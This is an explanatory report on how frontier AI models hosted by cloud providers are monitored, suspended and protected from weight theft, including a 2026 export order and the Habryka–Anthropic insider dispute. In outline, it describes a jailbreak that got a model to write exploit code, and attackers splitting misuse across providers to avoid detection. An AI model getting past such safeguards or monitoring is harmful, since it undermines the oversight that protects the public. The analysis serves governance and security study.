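Anthropic still requires human review, but Amazon now does it. This suits customers who trust Amazon with their data but not Anthropic. It also means that one company, Amazon, holds the weights and the prompts and does most of the supervision. If Amazon's reviewers miss a new kind of jailbreak, Anthropic can't go back through the conversations to find it.

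An attacker could also split a campaign between Bedrock, Google Cloud and Anthropic's own service, so that each company saw only part of it. The companies could reduce this problem by warning each other without sharing prompts, but it isn't public whether they do.

Anthropic has published fairly specific rules for its own reviewers. Nobody can read retained conversations by default, only a small approved group can open flagged ones, and a tamper-proof log records each access. AWS has published much less detail about its reviews.

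### Letting the customer keep the evidence

Anthropic has since proposed storing the prompts in a third place, the customer's own cloud storage. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the system, which Anthropic designed with more than 100 businesses and the three big clouds. The customer can encrypt the stored conversations with its own keys. Automated systems search a rolling window of them for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberweapons or the use of stolen logins, and send any warnings straight to the customer, without Anthropic's employees needing to read anything.

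Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from the autumn of 2026. Until then, eligible businesses can use Fable with no retention, though on Bedrock this option ends on December 31. GitHub (2026), which offers Fable in its Copilot coding assistant, set a similar deadline and said continued use would then require the new safeguards.

A bank executive quoted in Anthropic's announcement described an arrangement in which the bank keeps its data "while Anthropic operates the detection". For Bedrock, AWS says it plans to support customers' own keys and storage for automated abuse detection, but it doesn't say whether Anthropic's systems or AWS's will run the detection. If Anthropic's do, its software, though not its staff, will again process Bedrock customers' prompts.

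Sending warnings to the customer should work well when an outsider has stolen an employee's login, but badly if the customer's management is behind the misuse. Anthropic reduces that risk by limiting the system to eligible organisations, and in *Covered Models* it reserves the right to withdraw the interim arrangement in response to misuse. Real-time classifiers still check every request, whatever the customer stores.

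### The order to suspend Fable and Mythos

On June 12, three days after Fable's launch, Anthropic received an export-control order from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The order required the company to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring the Fable or Mythos models to any other country or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the order and reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

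Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, although Lutnick had not ordered it to cut off Americans. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company did this because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check users' nationality.

Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The government issued the order after learning of their report. Anthropic later tested several weaker models, including some from other developers, and found that they could do the same things. Anthropic complied with the order, but its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called it a disproportionate response to a narrow jailbreak.

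The clearest record of a cloud's response comes from Amazon. On the evening of the order, AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions", according to Reuters' *AWS- Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5*. So Amazon carried out a decision that Anthropic had made.

Google Cloud recorded Fable's launch in its June release notes but not the suspension, and a later post on its developer forum said only that Fable would be "returning soon". Google ran the inference for its Claude service at the time, so it presumably blocked requests as Amazon did. On Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic ran Fable itself and could stop it without Microsoft's help.

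| Service | Who could stop inference directly | When Fable returned |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own services | Anthropic | July 1 |
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | By July 5 on the bedrock-mantle endpoint, possibly earlier on the other |
| Google Cloud | Google | Soon after July 1 |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Soon after July 1 |

### How the models came back

On June 26, Lutnick first loosened the order for Mythos by exempting a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and Anthropic's, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He reserved the right to change the list at any time. On June 30, he withdrew the controls on both models.

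In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the technique from Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It restored Fable on its own services the next day and promised to bring it back to the clouds "as quickly as possible". *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that all three clouds soon followed. Classmethod's *I Found That Claude Fable 5 Can Now Be Called* reports that the company couldn't find Fable on the bedrock-mantle endpoint on July 1 but could call it there on July 5.

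The clouds' delay of up to a few days roughly indicates how long a safety update can take to reach a model that another company serves. Part of the delay may have been ordinary caution about restarting a busy service. Such a delay matters little while the model is off, but if Anthropic found a dangerous jailbreak in a running model, attackers could keep using the jailbreak on Bedrock until Amazon installed the fix.

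The episode was a fairly easy test of withdrawal, since Anthropic had a legal order and Amazon had every reason to cooperate. The withdrawal took one evening. This is much weaker evidence of what would happen if a developer wanted to withdraw a profitable model and the cloud disagreed. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* lists an end-of-life date no earlier than June 9, 2027, and promises customers a "legacy period" of at least six months. An emergency evidently overrides those terms, but the private contracts determine whether a developer can declare one on its own judgement.

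Amazon could stop customers from calling Fable without deleting any copies of its weights, and no company announced deleting any. So everyone who could reach the weights on June 11 could probably still reach them on June 13.

The order might have applied to some of those people. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that a broad reading of the order could require licences for foreign employees who maintain AI infrastructure. A Canadian engineer at Amazon with access to Fable's weights might then have needed a licence, even with every customer cut off. The government withdrew the order before anyone settled the question.

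The law firm also considers it new for the government to treat remote use of a model as an export, since official advice had long suggested that it was not one. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's legal powers.

### Claude on classified networks

A developer may have no connection to a model that runs on an isolated military network. The Pentagon had been using Claude on classified systems, and whether Anthropic could still interfere with the model became a central issue in their 2026 dispute.

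The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to supply Claude without restrictions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Anthropic sued. The government argued in a March court filing that Anthropic "could attempt to disable its technology" or change the model's behaviour before or during military operations, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*.

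In an April 22 filing to the federal appeals court in Washington, Anthropic said that once the Pentagon has deployed Claude, the company has no visibility into it, no technical ability to control it and no "kill switch", as reported in Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic added that the Pentagon can test each model before using it.

At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas suggested setting aside "the concern about the kill switch in real time", because the military would need a new model within months and could not fully predict how it would behave (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). The government also feared hidden restrictions in the software. Anthropic's lawyer replied that the company could not alter its tools without the military's permission (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

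By late August the government had backed away from the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access, and nobody in the litigation disputed that Anthropic lacks it. The government's remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic. Anthropic had an obvious interest in denying that it controlled the model, but the Pentagon knows its own networks and had every incentive to prove otherwise, so the lack of dispute is unusually good evidence.

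Isolation prevents a supplier from switching off a military system in the middle of an operation, but it also means that Anthropic gives up nearly everything in the Bedrock table. Anthropic can't fix a jailbreak, suspend an account or see whether users break its rules. It can still influence the model through the training it did beforehand, the terms of the contract and the next version, if the customer accepts one.

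The customer can replace Claude on a classified network in minutes, although retraining its users takes much longer, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. The Pentagon planned to phase Claude out within six months. Without a connection to the network, Anthropic would have to rely on the Pentagon, or whichever company ran the machines, to confirm that every copy of the weights had been deleted.

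### OpenAI's weights at Los Alamos

OpenAI had already placed a model on a government computer. In January 2025, it announced that it and Microsoft would deploy one of its o-series reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. Scientists at two other weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share the model. Los Alamos later moved Venado to a classified network.

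OpenAI published few conditions on the laboratories' use of its model. For work on nuclear security, it promised a careful and selective review of uses and said that its researchers with security clearances would advise on safety. Supervision therefore depends on people who can enter the laboratory or discuss classified work, whereas a commercial service would use classifiers and stored prompts. Those researchers can object to a proposed use, but they would learn of any other use only if the laboratory told them or gave them access to its records.

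The transfer also added a government laboratory to the organisations that could probably copy an OpenAI model. Los Alamos has guards, vetted staff and long experience of keeping secrets, so an outside thief might find Venado harder to reach than a commercial data centre. But Los Alamos's administrators control the machine, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have published any technical limit on their access to the weights, or any deadline for the laboratory to delete them.

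## Do developers' security promises cover the cloud's own employees?

Most contracts between developers and clouds are secret, but developers also publish promises about how well they protect their models. In November 2025, Oliver Habryka argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that Anthropic was probably breaking one of its promises. Habryka runs LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss AI risk. He pointed out that Anthropic had promised to protect Claude's weights from corporate spies, but kept copies in data centres whose owners might employ such spies.

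The argument that followed was mostly about the word "insider". Anthropic had excluded some insiders from its promise, and it was unclear whether the excluded group included a cloud company's employees. Habryka probably had the better reading of the text, but a theft of this kind was unlikely, and he couldn't show that one would have succeeded. Anthropic has since replaced the policy, and the current version doesn't mention cloud staff.

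### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic made the promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on May 14, 2025. The policy tied a model's protections to its abilities. It required AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or other weapons of mass destruction. For such a model, Anthropic had to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

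Anthropic listed the attackers it had in mind, including criminal groups, terrorists, "corporate espionage teams" and "internal employees". It left out state programmes that specifically target the company. It also left out about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can build new attacks from previously unknown software flaws.

A footnote to the words "internal employees" added another exception. Anthropic would guard against "basic" insiders but not "sophisticated" ones. Insiders count as sophisticated, whatever their skill, if they have lasting access to "systems that process model weights" or can request temporary access.

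Before May 2025, the only insiders Anthropic's security promise explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Anthropic called the broader exclusion it then adopted "a minor revision". It reasoned that a weapons disaster would probably require many people to get a model without safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than a theft. It concluded that the few employees who could steal the model added little risk.

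Anthropic also had to document how its models would meet the standard "even if they are deployed in a third-party partner's environment", but the policy didn't require Anthropic to publish that documentation in full.

### Habryka's argument

Habryka reasoned in five steps:

1. Customers can use Claude in many Amazon, Google and Microsoft regions, so its weights must be in many of those companies' ordinary data centres.
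2. A senior executive at one of the companies could order a corporate espionage team to take the weights. The team could get to a machine by altering entry records, or by having a new copy of the model sent to a machine it controls.
3. With unlimited physical access, a competent team could extract the weights from a running machine without much difficulty.
4. Anthropic had promised protection from corporate espionage teams, and none of its exceptions covered these ones.
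5. Anthropic was therefore probably breaking its policy.

He had sent Anthropic roughly the same argument a month or two earlier. He published it on the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Microsoft and Nvidia. In an added postscript, he suggested that Microsoft's weaker security might let in many other attackers too, but said he was "really not confident" about this.

### How Anthropic replied

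Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied under the post that Anthropic extends ASL-3 protections to every place it deploys its models and that "cloud environments are no different". He wrote that Anthropic had made no exceptions for the clouds Habryka named, and that he couldn't discuss specific partnerships.

Habryka asked whether this meant that none of the three companies could extract the weights even if its executives supported the attempt. According to Habryka, Clinton answered briefly that the May 2025 exclusion of sophisticated insiders addressed the concern. Clinton's two answers are consistent, because if ASL-3 never covered a host's executives, Anthropic could apply every ASL-3 protection in the clouds without protecting against them.

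Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, took the same position more openly. In comments on the same page as Clinton's reply, he wrote that the threat was "out of scope" for the policy. He also doubted that cloud providers have teams whose job is to steal from partners, or that their executives would approve a theft unless AI became far more capable.

### Who counts as an insider?

Karnofsky's defence works only if a company's insiders can include another company's employees. He looked up "insider risk" and found a definition from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that seemed to support him. CISA defines an insider as anyone with authorised access to an organisation's resources, which can include contractors, vendors and repair staff. Karnofsky thought these people belonged in one category because they are all hard to defend against, and because a company already has its own reasons to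 vet them and limit their number.

The policy's wording supports Habryka's reading. Anthropic attached the footnote to "internal employees", and its explanation of the change mentioned the small number of "employees" who might be capable of theft. It would be odd to call Amazon's data centre managers Anthropic's internal employees. Habryka reported that the five to 15 people and two AI models he had asked about the policy agreed with him, but this is weak evidence because he chose the people and wrote the questions. He put the chance that a neutral judge would agree with him at 75%.

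The size of the group also depends on the definition. Habryka estimated that the broad reading covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, while he and the people he asked had expected 50 to 100. If each person independently had a one-in-10,000 chance of attempting a theft in a given year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one attempt that year would be about 0.7% with 75 people and about 22% with 2,500.

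Karnofsky replied that he didn't think thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorised access to the weights, and that Anthropic's own staff would outnumber the outsiders who met the definition of a sophisticated insider. He had understood the term to mean someone with authorised access to the weights themselves. But the footnote refers to access to the systems that process the weights, and Karnofsky said he had asked around and still wasn't sure why.

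| Meaning of "sophisticated insider" | Who it covers | Would the policy cover a theft ordered by a host's executive? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own staff with access to the systems | 50 to 100 people, in Habryka's estimate | Yes, as corporate espionage |
| Anyone with access to the systems, whoever employs them | 2,000 to 3,000 people, in Habryka's estimate | No |
| Anyone with authorised access to the weights | Mostly Anthropic's staff, according to Karnofsky | Yes, unless the people involved have that authorisation |

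Karnofsky's definition excludes fewer people from the promise, but it also weakens his defence. Few technicians or managers at Amazon are likely to have permission to open Claude's weights. Without it, they aren't sophisticated insiders, so the promise does cover a spy team made up of such people, as Habryka pointed out. The exception might still apply if the executives themselves had authorised access, but he found it strange to think that Anthropic had authorised Microsoft's Satya Nadella or Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, to see Claude's weights.

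Karnofsky objected that some of this misrepresented him, and that Anthropic would still treat a theft by an excluded attacker as a security incident. He also guessed that people who can log in to the machines but aren't permitted to see the weights would find it hard to take them, though he wasn't confident. If he was right, Anthropic might have kept its promise whatever "insider" meant.

Another commenter noted that criminal groups, which Anthropic did promise to stop, often break in by taking over an insider's account. A broad exception therefore also weakens protection against criminals if it leaves many accounts poorly protected. Anthropic reduces this risk among its own staff by requiring a second person to approve access to weights, but each host would need a similar safeguard.

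If the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic's chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, would decide what the text meant, and the company would aim to clarify it in the next update. About once a year, an outside firm was to check compliance with only the policy's main procedures, so no outsider had the job of deciding whether Habryka was right.

### Do the other steps hold up?

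Habryka probably overestimated the number of sites that held Claude's weights, because customers can call a model from a region that has no copy of it. He also included Microsoft too early, since the version of Claude hosted on Azure didn't arrive until the following June. But he was right about Amazon and Google, and a thief would need access to only one site to steal the weights.

The second step, that an executive could arrange access, is sound as a claim about ability. The executive would need help from technicians, whoever keeps the entry records, and engineers who know which machines hold Claude. Any of them might refuse or report the plan, but they all work for the same company, and Anthropic couldn't refuse on their behalf. Where the cloud runs the inference, as on Bedrock, it could release software that copies the weights without sending anyone into the building. This makes the step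 stronger than Habryka's own version of it.

The third step drew the most technical objection. One commenter argued that a well-run cloud, such as Amazon's with its Nitro system, stops individual operators from getting around its controls, even if they can enter the server room. The evidence about Nitro supports this for an employee acting alone. But NCC Group's review of Nitro excluded physical security, and Habryka was describing a company that decides to attack its own machines. Google and Microsoft also don't appear to make a claim as strong as Amazon's.

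Habryka conceded that a thief "can't just walk up" to a machine and take the weights, but thought a "mildly sophisticated" team with unlimited access to the hardware could do it. He may have underestimated the difficulty for a very large model, because its weights are spread across several accelerators. He also inferred that Anthropic's hosts didn't yet have the protections against a machine's owner described in a design paper by Anthropic and Pattern Labs. That was a reasonable guess, but the paper is only indirect evidence because it describes what data centres should do, not what Anthropic's hosts were already doing.

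On the fourth step, one exception might fit the clouds better than Habryka allowed. He argued that the clouds weren't among the ten or so excluded groups, partly because the theft wouldn't require a new kind of attack. But Anthropic defined those groups by their capabilities, not their methods. Google's Project Zero team looks for unknown flaws in software, and few non-state organisations have more money or engineers than the big clouds. Anthropic's reason for the exception, that the model would add little to these groups' ability to do harm, also fits a large cloud company fairly well. Neither Clinton nor Karnofsky used this argument in the public thread.

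The standard was also less absolute than the argument implies, because a company can be "highly protected" against "most" attackers and still lose its weights to an unusually well-placed one. Still, a company that lists corporate espionage teams among the threats it must address should have a good answer about the three teams with the easiest access. Anthropic may have had one that it couldn't share. On the public evidence, Habryka showed that the promise was broader than Anthropic intended, but not that Anthropic broke it.

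### How likely was a theft?

Anthropic's promise was about protection, so the company could have broken it even if no one tried to steal Claude. Habryka thought there was a 50% chance that at least one of Google, Amazon and Microsoft had a team capable of such a theft, and a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year. The second estimate covered the weights of any competing developer, not only Anthropic's.

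No such attempt appears to have become public in the following year. This is weak evidence of whether 6% was right, because an event forecast at 6% probably won't happen, and a careful thief might never be discovered.

Max Hodak, a technology entrepreneur, told Habryka that the idea was absurd. He argued that if Microsoft were caught, it would lose far more in market value than it could have gained, and its executives could go to prison. Habryka responded by citing Volkswagen, whose managers committed fraud over diesel emissions for what he considered a smaller prize.

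He also described a situation in which theft might pay. Suppose that 30% of Microsoft's share price depends on having the best model, that stealing Claude's weights makes this 10 percentage points more likely, and that the chance of getting caught is 10%. The expected gain is then

0.30 × 0.10 = 3% of the company's value

With a 10% chance of discovery, the theft would be a bad bet only if getting caught cost more than 30% of the company's value. These assumptions are generous to the thief. A copy of Claude probably wouldn't help Microsoft that much, especially since the company would have to hide the source of its progress. Habryka agreed that the bet looked poor in 2025, but thought that could change within months.

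Karnofsky had a different reason for not worrying. He thought the main danger from models at this level was misuse by individuals or small terrorist groups, and that a theft by Microsoft would add little to it. He accepted that this could change with more capable AI. Habryka found the priority reasonable and said leaving out large American competitors was probably fine, but he objected that Anthropic hadn't clearly said it was doing this. He had long doubted that the policy would predict Anthropic's actions, and he wanted other people to know that too.

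Habryka suggested that Anthropic add an explicit exception for major computing providers to the text, stop using the word "insider" for the people it meant to exclude, or at least define the word. Karnofsky said he would push for a clarification or revision in the next version.

### What version 3 changed

Anthropic released the next version, a complete rewrite, on February 24, 2026. Until then, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. Anthropic now argued that if one careful developer paused while less careful ones carried on, the world could end up less safe. It therefore separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it could not commit to following alone.

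Four smaller revisions followed, ending with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8. The table compares it with the version Habryka criticised.

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate spies | On the list of attackers to stop | Not mentioned |
| Insiders | Basic insiders covered, sophisticated ones excluded | Recommendations for the most capable AI cover malicious employees and "other insiders" |
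| Models on a partner's machines | Anthropic must document how they meet the standard | No equivalent rule |
| Major contracts | The Responsible Scaling Officer reviews them | The same |
| Consequence of missing the standard | Restrict or stop deployment and training | No automatic restriction in most cases |

Version 3.4 doesn't name cloud staff or define "other insiders", so the old question could come up again. Its most detailed passage on insiders recommends controls on employees and contractors, "up to and including the company's CEO". None of the four revisions since February lists a change concerning insiders or hosts. Anthropic has therefore removed the sentence that caused the dispute without adopting any of Habryka's fixes.

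Some of the old protection probably remains. Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for models that could help people make known chemical or biological weapons. These presumably still include its 2025 requirement that partners adopt equivalent security controls, including protection against insiders. The 2025 report also listed attacks on cloud providers among the ways someone might reach Claude. But it classed them as one of several "supply chain attacks", which treats the cloud provider as a victim that a thief might go through rather than a possible thief itself.

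For more capable AI, Anthropic recommends security roughly equal to RAND's fourth level, which is meant to stop most operations by leading state hackers. For AI that can automate research, it adds that companies under a credible industry-wide safety regime needn't treat each other as threats to their weights, because a responsible company is unlikely to cause a catastrophe with stolen weights, whatever it might gain commercially. This exemption is the closest the policy comes to a rule about hosts. If Google and Anthropic both joined such a regime, Anthropic could leave Google off its list of threats even though Google holds copies of Claude. Anthropic doesn't name any existing regime that would qualify.

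Another rule could eventually have the opposite effect. Anthropic promises "a significant effort" to match a competitor's protection if the competitor has adopted it, it works much better against the risks Anthropic considers most important, and Anthropic could copy it at similar cost. If OpenAI showed that hardware protection kept Google from reaching OpenAI's weights, Anthropic might have to try to do the same, though it wouldn't have to delay its models in the meantime.

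### Would the new reports tell us?

The rewritten policy requires Anthropic to publish a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. These documents could cover hosts in much more detail than the policy does. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) reports that the company had begun work on two "moonshot R&D" projects by April. The policy describes such projects as a search for unusual ways to protect against the world's best-resourced attackers. Anthropic has already researched protection from a machine's owner, so the projects could well include it.

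Anthropic describes the goals in its roadmap as public goals rather than "hard commitments", and they can change. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) shows, for example, that in October the company removed a goal about finding jailbreaks because it had met the goal early. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that the company promises to make a good argument for safety and then decides for itself whether the argument is good. Anthropic would also decide for itself whether its hosts are secure enough.

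Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on the security of model weights in an appendix about monitoring how Anthropic uses its own models. That placement suggests a concern with what AI systems inside the company might do, which is a separate threat from a cloud host secretly copying weights.

Anthropic may have studied that threat without publishing the results. It removes sensitive details from both documents before releasing them, and the policy cites details about "organizations with whom we work" as an example of what Anthropic may remove from risk reports. This is reasonable, since a description of how Amazon stores Claude would be useful to thieves. But it also means the threat's absence from the public versions isn't evidence that the private ones omit it.

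An outside reviewer could read the fuller version. Anthropic requires an outside review when a report covers AI that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can also request one. Reviewers must have no financial ties to Anthropic and must have experience testing AI for dangerous abilities. The policy doesn't require experience in data centre security, which a reviewer would need to judge whether a host could take the weights.

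### How other policies treat hosts

Other policies have similar gaps. RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights defined five security levels that several developers now refer to. Level 2 should stop most opportunistic professional hackers, and level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 is meant to stop ordinary operations by leading states' hackers, and level 5 is meant to stop the operations those states care about most.

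During the dispute, a commenter searched RAND's report for the word "insider". According to the comment, reproduced under Habryka's post, RAND gave "company employees" as an example of an insider threat, so the term could include other people, but almost everywhere else RAND mentioned only employees. The levels also rank attackers mainly by skill and resources, which doesn't account for the advantage a host has from already controlling the machines. A developer might meet level 3 by stopping a dishonest technician at Amazon and still have no protection from Amazon itself.

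OpenAI also relies on outside hosts, so it has at least as much reason as Anthropic to address the problem. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for restricted access, monitoring and independent audits once a model becomes highly capable, but doesn't appear to specify whether a supplier's staff count as potential attackers. OpenAI separately promises that nobody will gain access to its models without its approval. Like Karnofsky's definition, this promise is weak because it concerns only permission.

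Google, Microsoft and Amazon largely run their own models on their own machines, so their data centre staff are insiders in the ordinary sense. Google DeepMind recommended security roughly in line with RAND's levels 2 to 4 in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025 version), depending on what a model can do. In its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), Microsoft promised to protect high-risk models against most criminal groups and insiders. Amazon listed Nitro among its protections in its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2025).

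These three companies wrote their frameworks mainly for models they develop themselves, and the frameworks don't clearly cover Claude or GPT weights that the companies hold for someone else. If Anthropic leaves a host's employees for the host to cover, and Amazon's framework covers only Amazon's models, an Amazon engineer with access to Claude's weights could be covered by neither company's framework. Amazon's general security rules and its contract with Anthropic would still apply to the engineer, but neither is a public promise about Claude's weights.

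The European Union's *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI (2025) comes closest to covering a host's staff. Companies can follow this voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have signed it. Signatories must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders. They must keep a register of every device and location that stores the weights, limit physical access to those systems, and vet employees and contractors who could gain access. The code calls for confidential computing where appropriate, though companies can choose other measures that achieve the same goals.

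These rules apply wherever the weights are, so a developer can't easily meet them without knowing what its hosts do. But the code doesn't appear to require protection against a host whose management orders a theft. It does require developers to report on their security measures to the EU's AI Office, which could ask Anthropic or OpenAI which of a cloud's employees can reach the weights.
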